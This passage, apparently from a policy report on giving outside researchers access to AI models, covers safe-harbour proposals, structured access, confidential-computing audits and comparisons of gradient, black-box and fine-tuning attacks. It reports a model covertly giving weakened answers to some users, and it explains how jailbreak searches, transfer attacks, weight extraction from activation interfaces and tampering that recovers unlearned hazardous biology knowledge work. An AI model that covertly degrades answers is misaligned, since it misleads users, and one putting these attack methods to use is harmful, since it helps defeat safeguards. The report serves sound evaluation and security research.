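Longpre and colleagues propose a *safe harbour* with a legal part, in which a company promises not to take action against good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, and a technical part, in which it protects researchers' accounts from suspension. They suggest letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts to protect, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024.

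Criminals might pose as researchers. The legal promise would do little to protect them, because anyone who uses a flaw to cause harm has broken the disclosure policy. Protecting accounts is riskier because it lets people keep asking for dangerous material. Its safety depends on how carefully the universities or nonprofits choose whom to protect.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, another version of the paper, reports that OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, another AI developer, allowed adversarial testing but did not explicitly promise legal protection. Meta and Anthropic protected only traditional security research and kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher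 was acting in good faith, which makes their protection least reliable for researchers whose findings embarrass the company.

Stanford HAI reported in its February 2025 summary of the review that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms, introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to build an industry framework for protecting people who study flaws in AI systems. The safe harbor still depends on companies choosing to offer that protection.

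Governments have done less for this group. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The policy may not cover someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm, because that is not obviously a security flaw. It also does not stop companies from suing. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the promise.

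More recent proposals give formal roles to chosen assessors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) describes plans for independent audits, certified verification organisations, a single testing body, government approval before release and evaluators embedded in companies. Any of these could improve scrutiny, but none is designed to protect a researcher whose only access is through an account.

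### What the developer still controls

Suppose a researcher sends a model 1,000 prompts and gets five harmful answers. A month later, a second researcher repeats the test and gets none. If the true rate of harmful answers were still 0.5%, the chance of getting none would be 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so something has probably changed. It could be the model, a filter or the developer's standing instructions, and the second researcher cannot tell which. With only 200 prompts, the chance of getting none would be 37% even if nothing had changed, so the result would be weak evidence of a change.

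Amazon's finding is now hard to replicate for this reason. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Flaws are reported so that they can be fixed, but the public can no longer use the service to judge how serious the original behaviour was. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic warns that the filters may change again.

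Outside testers can also lose access to a model. Hall treats the 11 working jailbreaks as a minimum because the suspension of Fable 5 cut 0DIN's testing short. OpenAI announced on July 9 that its biological programme would drop GPT-5.5 after July 27 and cover only GPT-5.6. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers often need continual access to a model that does not change.

Hidden features are even harder to detect, because a tester may not know there is anything to look for. At its launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave weakened answers to some requests about advanced AI development and did not tell the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who sent 1,000 requests typical of that traffic would have had about a one in four chance of including an affected one,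 and even then would have seen only a mediocre answer.

Critics learned of the feature from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its safety testing. This is a counterexample to Google's claim, or at least to the word "always" in it. A tester who suspected the feature could have focused on questions about AI development, but people had reason to suspect it because of the system card.

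Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after the launch. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its explanation that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. Fable 5 now visibly redirects such requests to an older model. This openness helps attackers as well as honest testers, but in this case Anthropic itself concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

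The safe harbour would remove only the first two obstacles in this table. The right-hand column gives one possible remedy for each.

| Obstacle | Would a safe harbour remove it? | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits for breaking the terms of service | Yes, through the legal part | Promise not to sue over good-faith research |
| Account bans | Largely, through the technical part | Protect approved accounts or hear appeals |
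| Unannounced changes to the model or filters | No | Keep dated, frozen copies of the whole system available |
| Retired versions | No | Keep them running for researchers |
| Hidden limits on answers | No | Notify users whenever a limit applies |
| Uncertainty about whether the model or a filter refused | No | Label each refusal with its source |

A developer could do everything in the right-hand column without giving anyone access to activations or gradients. Testers would still have to trust that the frozen copy was the system the developer's customers had used.

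## Publishing the weights or running internal tests under control

A researcher who downloads a model's weights has a copy that the developer cannot alter or withdraw. Two teams can compare hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) to confirm that they have the same version, and either can repeat the other's experiment years later. They can read activations, compute gradients or retrain the model without needing permission or risking the closure of an account.

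When a model's weights are published, the developer cannot see what outsiders test, so it cannot clean up in advance as Meta did when it tracked Japanese regulators' searches. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, call it trivial to keep test questions private when the weights are open.

Advocates of open release also want more people to be able to do safety research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, quote one of them, Connor Leahy, who argued that some important safety work requires access to large trained models. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), who do not take a side in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add that if today's models are fairly harmless and later ones may not be, now is a good time to do the research, and tight restrictions would waste that opportunity.

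Nobody can take back a release, though, and Kembery and colleagues point out that one company's mistake creates an indefinite risk in every country. Governments may even know less after a release, because nobody can monitor what people do with downloaded copies. These are weak objections to releasing a small model that writes simple poems, but very strong ones to releasing a model that can help make a nerve agent. Someone has to assess the model's capabilities before the release, so publishing the weights cannot help with that assessment.

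Findings on an open model may also fail to hold for a closed one. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models keep track of what a variable such as x stands for. GPT-4 did this easily but the open models of the time struggled, so the interviewee wondered whether the open models' mechanism was worth studying. This concern is weaker now that open models include GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters. But equally capable models can be trained very differently, and a hidden flaw in one is little evidence about the other. Methods probably carry over better than findings. A researcher can work out how to train a probe on an open model, then ask a closed model's developer for permission to repeat the procedure on that model.

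Defenders of structured access say that outsiders can run the same computations while the weights stay with the developer. Toby Shevlane, whose definition Bucknall and Trager quote, says such an arrangement aims to prevent users from doing harm with the system and from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. A developer could let ten teams compute gradients, cut off one that broke the rules, and give all of them access to a model before its release. The teams would also be studying the model that the company actually sells.

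The weakness is that the developer has to agree. It can refuse, offer an interface that lacks the function a test needs, or choose researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Kembery and colleagues doubt that companies will manage access responsibly when doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders.

### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager classified 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out how much access safety research requires. The table shows how the papers' authors accessed the models they studied.

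| Field | Papers | Their own organisation's model | API only | Open weights | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as intended) | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining internal workings) | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

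None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, and interpretability papers were the most likely to read or change a model's internals. Bucknall and Trager started with the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so the sample probably overstates how often researchers study their own employer's models. Academics had far fewer options, and only one of their 18 papers used internal access. Ten used open weights, five used an API and two used a mixture.

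Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them academics, said that access often determined which projects they pursued. Eight complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. Downloading the weights would not have prevented one mistake that Bucknall and Trager mention, in which an author attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback and then learned that the model had received no such training.

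People who evaluated models were the most content, and thought that plain queries could support a lot of useful work, preferably along with fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers wanted much more, and one said that they would "need everything", including the code. These researchers disagreed about whether an interface could support their work while keeping the parameters secret. One thought it could map where a model processes a piece of information without revealing any parameters. Another replied that such a tool would inevitably reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's components.

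Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" with these core features:

- information about each model's size, training data and fine-tuning
- the scores behind each token, and a choice of methods for picking tokens
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out
- fine-tuning on the researcher's examples, at a minimum
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

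The list does not include activations or gradients, so access limited to it would have served evaluators well but interpretability researchers badly. Bucknall and Trager nevertheless expected access to internals to become essential if interpretability methods matured. They suggested reserving the most sensitive access for the most trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, and having a board independent of the company's own research decide who qualifies.

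### An interface to the model's internals

Researchers can already work on the internals of some large models remotely through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service supported by the US National Science Foundation. Anyone can register for a free key. NDIF solves a practical problem with open weights, since few people can run the largest models themselves. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.1 would fill the memory of more than five NVIDIA H200 chips.

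A researcher writes an experiment in Python using a package called NNsight. The experiment might run a prompt, record the activations at layer 40, replace some of them and return the final scores. NNsight converts the experiment into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, where the weights are split across several processors. The servers carry out the operations as the model runs and send back the results. The researcher can do all this, and request gradients, "without taking custody of the weights", as NDIF puts it. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European cluster that uses the same tools.

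Users have to trust that the operator ran their experiment on the stated model. NDIF hosts open models, so a sceptic with enough hardware can download the same weights and check. A closed model's developer could offer the same interface, but its users could not check this for themselves.

### How activations can give away the weights

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a matrix W of about 16.8 million weights, which turns a list of inputs x into a list of outputs Wx. Suppose an interface returns Wx and the tester knows x.

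A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the danger. Let the rows of W be (2, 5) and (1, 3).

1. The input (1, 0) returns (2, 1), which is the first column of W.
2. The input (1, 1) returns (7, 4), which is the sum of both columns.
3. Subtracting the first answer from the second leaves (5, 3), the second column.

Two queries have revealed all four weights. For the full layer, the tester puts 4,096 known inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the answers side by side as the columns of Y. Then

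Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

The inverse X⁻¹ exists if the inputs are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. So 4,096 such inputs determine W exactly.

If the interface also shows the activations that enter the layer, the tester can use ordinary text instead of designing inputs. Each token supplies one x, and 4,096 tokens is roughly 3,000 words of English. The same text passes through every layer, so it could expose many matrices at once. Rounding would make the recovered weights approximate, and layers with more inputs need more text, but neither would protect the weights much. Gradients can leak W in a similar way, because the software computes them by multiplying by the same matrix.

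A rule against sharing weights is therefore not enough, since a tester could obey it and still copy the model without ever accessing the weight file.

The developer has to limit what the interface returns. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the exact activations. Suppose the interface trains a linear probe p on the layer's outputs and returns only its score, p·Wx. However many inputs the tester tries, they can learn at most the 4,096 numbers in the product of p and W, far too few to determine 16.8 million weights. But 4,096 independent probes, if the tester knows them, would reveal the whole matrix, so the developer must also limit the number of probes.

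Charnock and colleagues warn that testers can use even log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers. If the last layer turns 4,096 activations into scores for 100,000 tokens, those scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. A tester can find the number 4,096 by counting how many lists of scores it takes before every new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones.

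### The security cost of deeper access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, is the fullest account of these risks. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI developers. Google supported the project. The table gives the paper's ratings for three of the kinds of access it covers; a dash marks a risk judged not applicable.

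| Risk | Queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding the model from leaked know-how | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
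| Access that continues after the audit | Medium | – | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, is the riskiest kind of access overall. Query access is among the least risky, but someone can still use a model's answers to train an imitation of it.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and many of the incidents behind them did not involve auditors. The closest case is Meta's LLaMA, whose full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, after Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. This is a good argument against giving copies even to vetted researchers, but it has little bearing on an interface that never provides a copy.

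The high rating for tampering also depends on how access is arranged. Hurel and colleagues worry that a tampered model would affect everyone who used it afterwards. A tester who fine-tunes a separate copy, which the developer then deletes, affects no customers. The risk of misuse remains until the copy is deleted, because a copy trained to stop refusing harmful requests could help a dishonest tester plan a cyberattack.

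Many of the remedies are ordinary computer security measures, such as accounts that expire automatically, session logs, staff screening and contracts that require the destruction of data. Others restrict where the computation happens and what information can leave that environment.

### Writing the test against a mock model

Researchers can write a test without access to the real model's weights by using a mock model. Bucknall and Trager describe such a proposal from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The developer supplies a mock model that takes the same inputs and returns the same kinds of output as the real one, but has meaningless weights. The researcher writes and debugs the test on it. The developer then reads the code, runs it on the real model and returns the results.

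In principle this permits any computation that the developer approves, including gradients and fine-tuning. It suits tests that can be fully specified in advance much better than exploration, because researchers can't use a mock model's meaningless activations to decide where to look next. If each review took two business days and a researcher needed ten rounds to find the layer where a probe works, the reviews alone would take 20 business days, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for a whole evaluation.

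The developer has to trust its reviewers to notice code that extracts weights. The researcher has to trust the developer to run the code on the right model, report the true results, and keep the test secret after reading it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. A developer that knows the test questions can train its next model on them, perhaps by accident.

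### Working in a secure room

Researchers can explore more freely if they work on the developer's premises. There they could use a computer with full access to the weights and no outside connection, and see the result of one experiment before deciding on the next. Of the controlled arrangements, this comes closest to having a copy of the weights.

Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries routinely use, including on-site rooms for reviewing documents, escorts, personnel screening, temporary accounts and bans on wireless connections for visitors' devices. The developer's staff have to spend time on these precautions, and some may have no experience running them. Visitors have to travel and may be unable to bring their usual tools or computing power.

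Testing a model in a controlled room still requires trust on both sides. Visitors rely on the developer to load the right model. The developer relies on visitors not to carry its secrets to a competitor, which could happen unintentionally if the same people review several companies. An expert can't memorise 16.8 million weights but can easily remember an unusual design. The same concern applies to the evaluators embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

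### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to reduce how much an evaluator and a developer have to trust each other. The processor isolates a computation in an *enclave*, which neither the rest of the machine nor its owner can read. Trask and colleagues describe how the two sides can use one.

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
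2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the result. This signed report is an *attestation*.
4. Both sides compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. If they match, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test, both encrypted.
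5. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, and releases the results to whichever of them should receive them.

The hashes are useful only if people know what software they stand for. Ideally the software is public and anyone who builds it gets the same hash. If either side wants to hide part of its own code, the system can check that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

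In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot in which Google tried this with a closed model. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to look for harmful content specific to Singapore. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024 involved no secrets, because it used GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, all of it public.

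The Google pilot was an advance for anyone who needs to keep test questions secret. The evaluators judged only Gemini's answers and did not examine the model's internals. An ordinary API would also have kept the weights from them. The enclave added protection for the prompts against Google, but that protection was the weakest part of the pilot.

An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts, and Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators could not have all of Gemini's code inspected or checked against the approved list, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it would have taken too much work. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, disclose these limits, and AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted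 it. An evaluator who distrusted Google more might have insisted on another company's cloud, which would have exposed Google's weights to more risk.

Sources also differ on how well enclaves resist physical attacks. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by inspecting the memory chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds a trend towards fast enclaves that give up resistance to physical attacks. If the survey is right, an enclave's security depends a good deal on who has physical access to the server.

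### Reading activations inside an enclave

Speed is not a serious obstacle when the evaluator needs only the model's answers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field. For fine-tuning, *INTCC* (2026) found that the relative overhead fell as models grew.

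Running GLM-5.1 in an enclave slowed it by 6.7% in normal use and by 33.4% with a tool attached to record its activations. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the test on eight H200 chips, using an open-source recording tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report the results for Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used.

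The difference comes from how the software sends work to the graphics chip. Producing one token takes hundreds of operations. Normally the software records the sequence once, and the main processor can then replay it with a single instruction for each token. Replay skips the code that copies out activations, so the tool has to turn it off and issue the operations one at a time. This creates far more traffic between the two processors, which an enclave has to encrypt.

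These percentages don't include the slowdown from the tool itself. In the configuration for which McCann-Sayles and Verma give timings, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. An auditor who wants activations in an enclave therefore needs almost five times as much computing time as one who wants only answers, and most of the increase comes from the tool. This is manageable for a few thousand prompts. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could reduce the increase by turning replay off only for the layers under study.

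An enclave does not prevent the leak through Wx. If both sides approve code that returns the layer's outputs for 4,096 known inputs, the enclave will run the code and release those outputs. Pour Demain's design therefore includes controls on what data may leave the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar combination of an enclave, a standard interface for measuring internals and a filter on the results. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

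If the filter releases only a probe's average score, the weights are fairly safe, but a researcher who gets a strange average cannot look at the activations to find out why. Releasing the raw activations would let the researcher investigate, but it would put the weight matrices at risk again.

Attestation could also help with the problem of frozen copies, where testers have to trust that the version they examined is the one customers use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs a test in an enclave and publishes the signed result in a public registry. Users could then check whether the system they are using is the one that passed. This would require the developer to run its public service in a way that users can verify, which is a much larger commitment than hosting one audit.

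### What outsiders could use in 2026

| Arrangement | Model | Access to internals | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Open models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | Reading and changing | Anyone with a free key |
| Pour Demain's enclave test, as described by McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, an open model | Reading activations | Pour Demain, as a demonstration |
| Google's enclave pilot, as described by Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model | None | AVERI and Singapore's institute |

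None of these gave outsiders the internals of a closed model. NDIF offers the most access to the most people, but only to models whose weights are already public. Pour Demain showed that an auditor can read a very large model's activations inside an enclave, again with weights that didn't need protection. Google put valuable weights in an enclave but let out only text. OpenAI's plan for Goodfire to analyse its models' internals comes closer, but it covers only one chosen organisation working with the company.

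*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. Part of the gap is due to engineering. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100 chip, but Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need enclaves that span whole clusters. They also found, however, that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

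Defenders of open weights can fairly say that researchers using them ran internal tests throughout this period without waiting for a contract, though defenders of structured access can reply that none of those tests examined Gemini. Better enclaves would not resolve this disagreement, because a developer must still agree to put its model in one, and whoever launches an enclave can switch it off.

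## What gradients and fine-tuning reveal that queries miss

Secure rooms, enclaves and research interfaces take developers' time and add some risk, so it matters how much more outsiders find with them. Gradients help a tester search for inputs that make a model fail, but searches that use only the model's outputs often do about as well. Fine-tuning, however, has recovered knowledge that good searches over inputs missed.

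### What a gradient costs

Suppose a tester wants to find 20 tokens that, when added to a harmful request, make a model likely to comply. If the model turns each token into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the 20 tokens become 81,920 numbers. The tester measures progress with a loss L, which falls as compliance becomes more likely, and wants to know how much a small change in each number would change L.

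The simplest way to find out without gradients is to change the numbers one at a time. The tester runs the model on the current embeddings e, adds a small amount h to the first number, runs the model again and compares:

∂L/∂e₁ ≈ (L(e with h added to e₁) − L(e)) / h

Repeating this for every number takes 81,921 runs, including the one on the unchanged embeddings. A single backward pass gives all 81,920 figures at once. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) put the compute for a backward pass at about two ordinary runs. An ordinary run has to come first, so the whole gradient takes about as much compute as three runs, some 27,000 times less than the one-by-one estimate.

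This comparison is somewhat unfair to the tester without gradients, who could get a rougher estimate from far fewer runs by nudging all the numbers at once in random directions. But it also assumes that the tester can nudge an embedding, which is impossible for someone who can only type text.

Gradient access gives an attacker a decisive advantage against image models. A pixel's brightness can change very slightly, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, which is harder to do with text. Casper and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks dominate research on vision systems.

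### Why text weakens the advantage

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but a prompt can change only by whole tokens. The gradient may show that the loss would fall if one number in a token's embedding rose by 0.1, but there may be no token with the resulting embedding. The nearest real token can be so far away that the gradient predicts its effect on the loss poorly.

A one-dimensional embedding shows how a gradient can mispredict the effect of swapping tokens. Suppose the loss is L(e) = (e − 1)² and the current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2. For a step of 0.1, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.2, close to the true fall of 0.19. But if the only other token is at e = 3, the gradient predicts that switching to it will lower the loss by 6, when the switch actually raises the loss by 3.

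Gradient searches on text therefore use the gradient to choose which changes to test. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change a single token. The gradient ranks all of them using about as much compute as three runs of the model. In the GCG search that Ehghaghi and colleagues analyzed, each step then ran the model on 128 candidates, so the gradient accounted for only about 2% of the compute used to choose the next change. A tester without gradients uses almost as much compute per step but chooses the 128 candidates less well.

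How much gradients improve a search depends on the method. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four open models of up to 26 billion parameters, giving each method the same amount of computation and ranking them by how far they reduced the loss. The best gradient method had an average rank of about 3, and GCG, a common choice in safety benchmarks, had one of about 4.5. A version of the best method that used random numbers in place of the gradient averaged about 5.

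Only differences above 1.48 were statistically significant, so the search with random numbers was significantly worse than the best gradient search but not than GCG. Ben-Tov and Sharif call the search with random numbers a black-box method, but it could see the model's score for every possible token, which makes it grey-box in this report's terms. The result suggests that log-probabilities can replace much of what gradients offer in this kind of search, but it provides little evidence about testers who see only text.

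Existing gradient methods may also be some way from the best possible. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had AI agents redesign gradient searches and tested the results on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages for other models. On requests about weapons of mass destruction that the agents had not seen, the best new search succeeded up to 80% of the time, against 48% for the best published method. The agents mostly recombined published ideas. They had gradients throughout, so nobody knows whether the same effort would have improved searches without gradients as much.

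### Searches that see only answers

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG with two methods that need only the model's answers. One uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and the other puts the request into ready-made templates. The table gives the average computation, in trillions of operations, that each method needed before half of 200 harmful requests had succeeded. The share that had succeeded after ten steps is in brackets.

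| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after all training stages | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

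Gradient search ran for only ten steps here, which is very short for this method. At that length it looks inefficient, especially on the larger models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a normal GCG run as 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, compared with 1,280 here. Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed each run about 600 times as much computation as the largest figure in the table. The table is useful for deciding what to try first when time is short, but it is a poor guide to what a longer search would find.

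The last two rows matter most for an auditor. Extra safety training made Qwen3 somewhat harder to break with rewriting and slightly harder with templates, so an auditor who could only send queries would have reported a modest improvement. But gradient search succeeded almost twice as often after the training. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the model had trained on attacks in natural language, while gradient search finds strings of tokens that no one would write. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that the two kinds of search find different failures for this reason. Qwen3's weights are public, so real attackers can run the gradient search too. For a closed model, the finding would matter mainly if attackers could find the same strings another way.

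One such route is transfer, in which an attacker runs the gradient search on an open model and tries the results on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way. Ehghaghi and colleagues took strings that had worked for 99% of requests on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which stood in for a closed model. The strings worked for 15% of requests on Qwen3, and further searching on the small model barely helped.

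A 15% success rate may be enough for an attacker who needs one answer, but it is much less useful to an auditor, who cannot tell whether the other 85% of attempts failed because the target is robust or because the two models differ.

Sampling more answers to the same prompt sometimes finds a harmful one with less computation than using gradients to improve the prompt. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes about as much computation as generating 87 answers of 256 tokens. If a prompt already produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, 87 more tries have a 58% chance of finding one. If it does so once in a million times, the chance is below 1 in 10,000, and improving the prompt is a better use of the computation.

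The most efficient method also depends on which resource the tester is short of. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for such experiments, records model runs, elapsed time and operations separately, because a method can use little of one and a lot of another. An outside team with a week before release may care far more about time than about operations, while a researcher with an ordinary account may run out of permitted queries first.

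Human testers are still very good at breaking model defences. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They described gradient attacks on language models as "still unreliable" and recommended reinforcement learning, automated search over text and human testers instead. Where they tried both gradients and reinforcement learning on the same defence, gradients succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% and human testers in all of them. The comparison with automated search favours the humans, because more than 500 people entered the competition and a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it.

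Auditors without gradients are worse at finding harmful prompts, but probably not much worse if the developer provides log-probabilities and allows many queries. The Qwen3 result is still the best argument for having gradients. None of the direct comparisons used a leading closed model, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

Gradients regain much of their usefulness if the tester changes activations instead of text, because activations can change by any small amount. Casper and colleagues expect such attacks to expose some failures that are very hard to reach through inputs, including backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger). However, there may be no prompt that produces the altered activations. An auditor who finds a failure this way learns something about the model, but not necessarily about anything a user could make it do.

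### Recovering knowledge that models had supposedly lost

The same difficulty arises with *model tampering*, which means changing a model's weights or activations to test what it can be made to do. The most thorough comparison of tampering and input attacks is Che, Casper and colleagues' *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They studied unlearning, which is further training meant to remove one area of knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact.

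Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions during each training run and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then measured each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge on which random guessing scores about 0.25.

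Five attacks changed only the input. Two of them used gradients to choose the added text, one used the model's output probabilities, one had a language model write the text, and one was a prompt written by hand. The other six attacks tampered with the model:

- two altered its embeddings or activations
- one removed the 15% of weights that seemed least important
- one fine-tuned it on unrelated text from Wikipedia
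- two fine-tuned it on biology papers, either by adjusting all the weights or by training a small add-on to them (a technique called LoRA).

Each attack had to work for every question, so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge and not a trick that forced particular answers. The table shows results for the best version from each method. The last column is an overall score, which is 0 for the original model and would be 1 for a model that could only guess about hazardous biology and had lost nothing else.

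| Unlearning method | Accuracy before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
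| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Representation rerouting had the highest unlearning score. It trains a model so that its activations on a hazardous topic point in directions unrelated to the original ones. This cut accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, which is close to guessing. The best of the five input attacks recovered 0.02 of the lost 0.44, while the best tampering attack recovered 0.40. An auditor who had tried only input attacks could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

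Permission to change the model made the difference. Two of the input attacks used gradients, so this is not a comparison between black-box and white-box testing. An auditor who used gradients only to search for prompts could still have missed the knowledge.

Fine-tuning on biology papers appears to uncover hazardous knowledge already in the model rather than teach it something new. In one run, a single weight update on 64 papers from a set chosen to be non-hazardous raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A model could hardly learn so much about a subject from one update on harmless papers.

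Fine-tuning was also cheap. Che and colleagues count between 1 and 16 forward and backward passes for each fine-tuning attack, compared with 2,560 to 25,600 forward passes for the input attacks that used gradients. (Their detailed settings include some runs of 25 and 50 steps, so 16 is too low as a maximum, but the gap remains enormous.)

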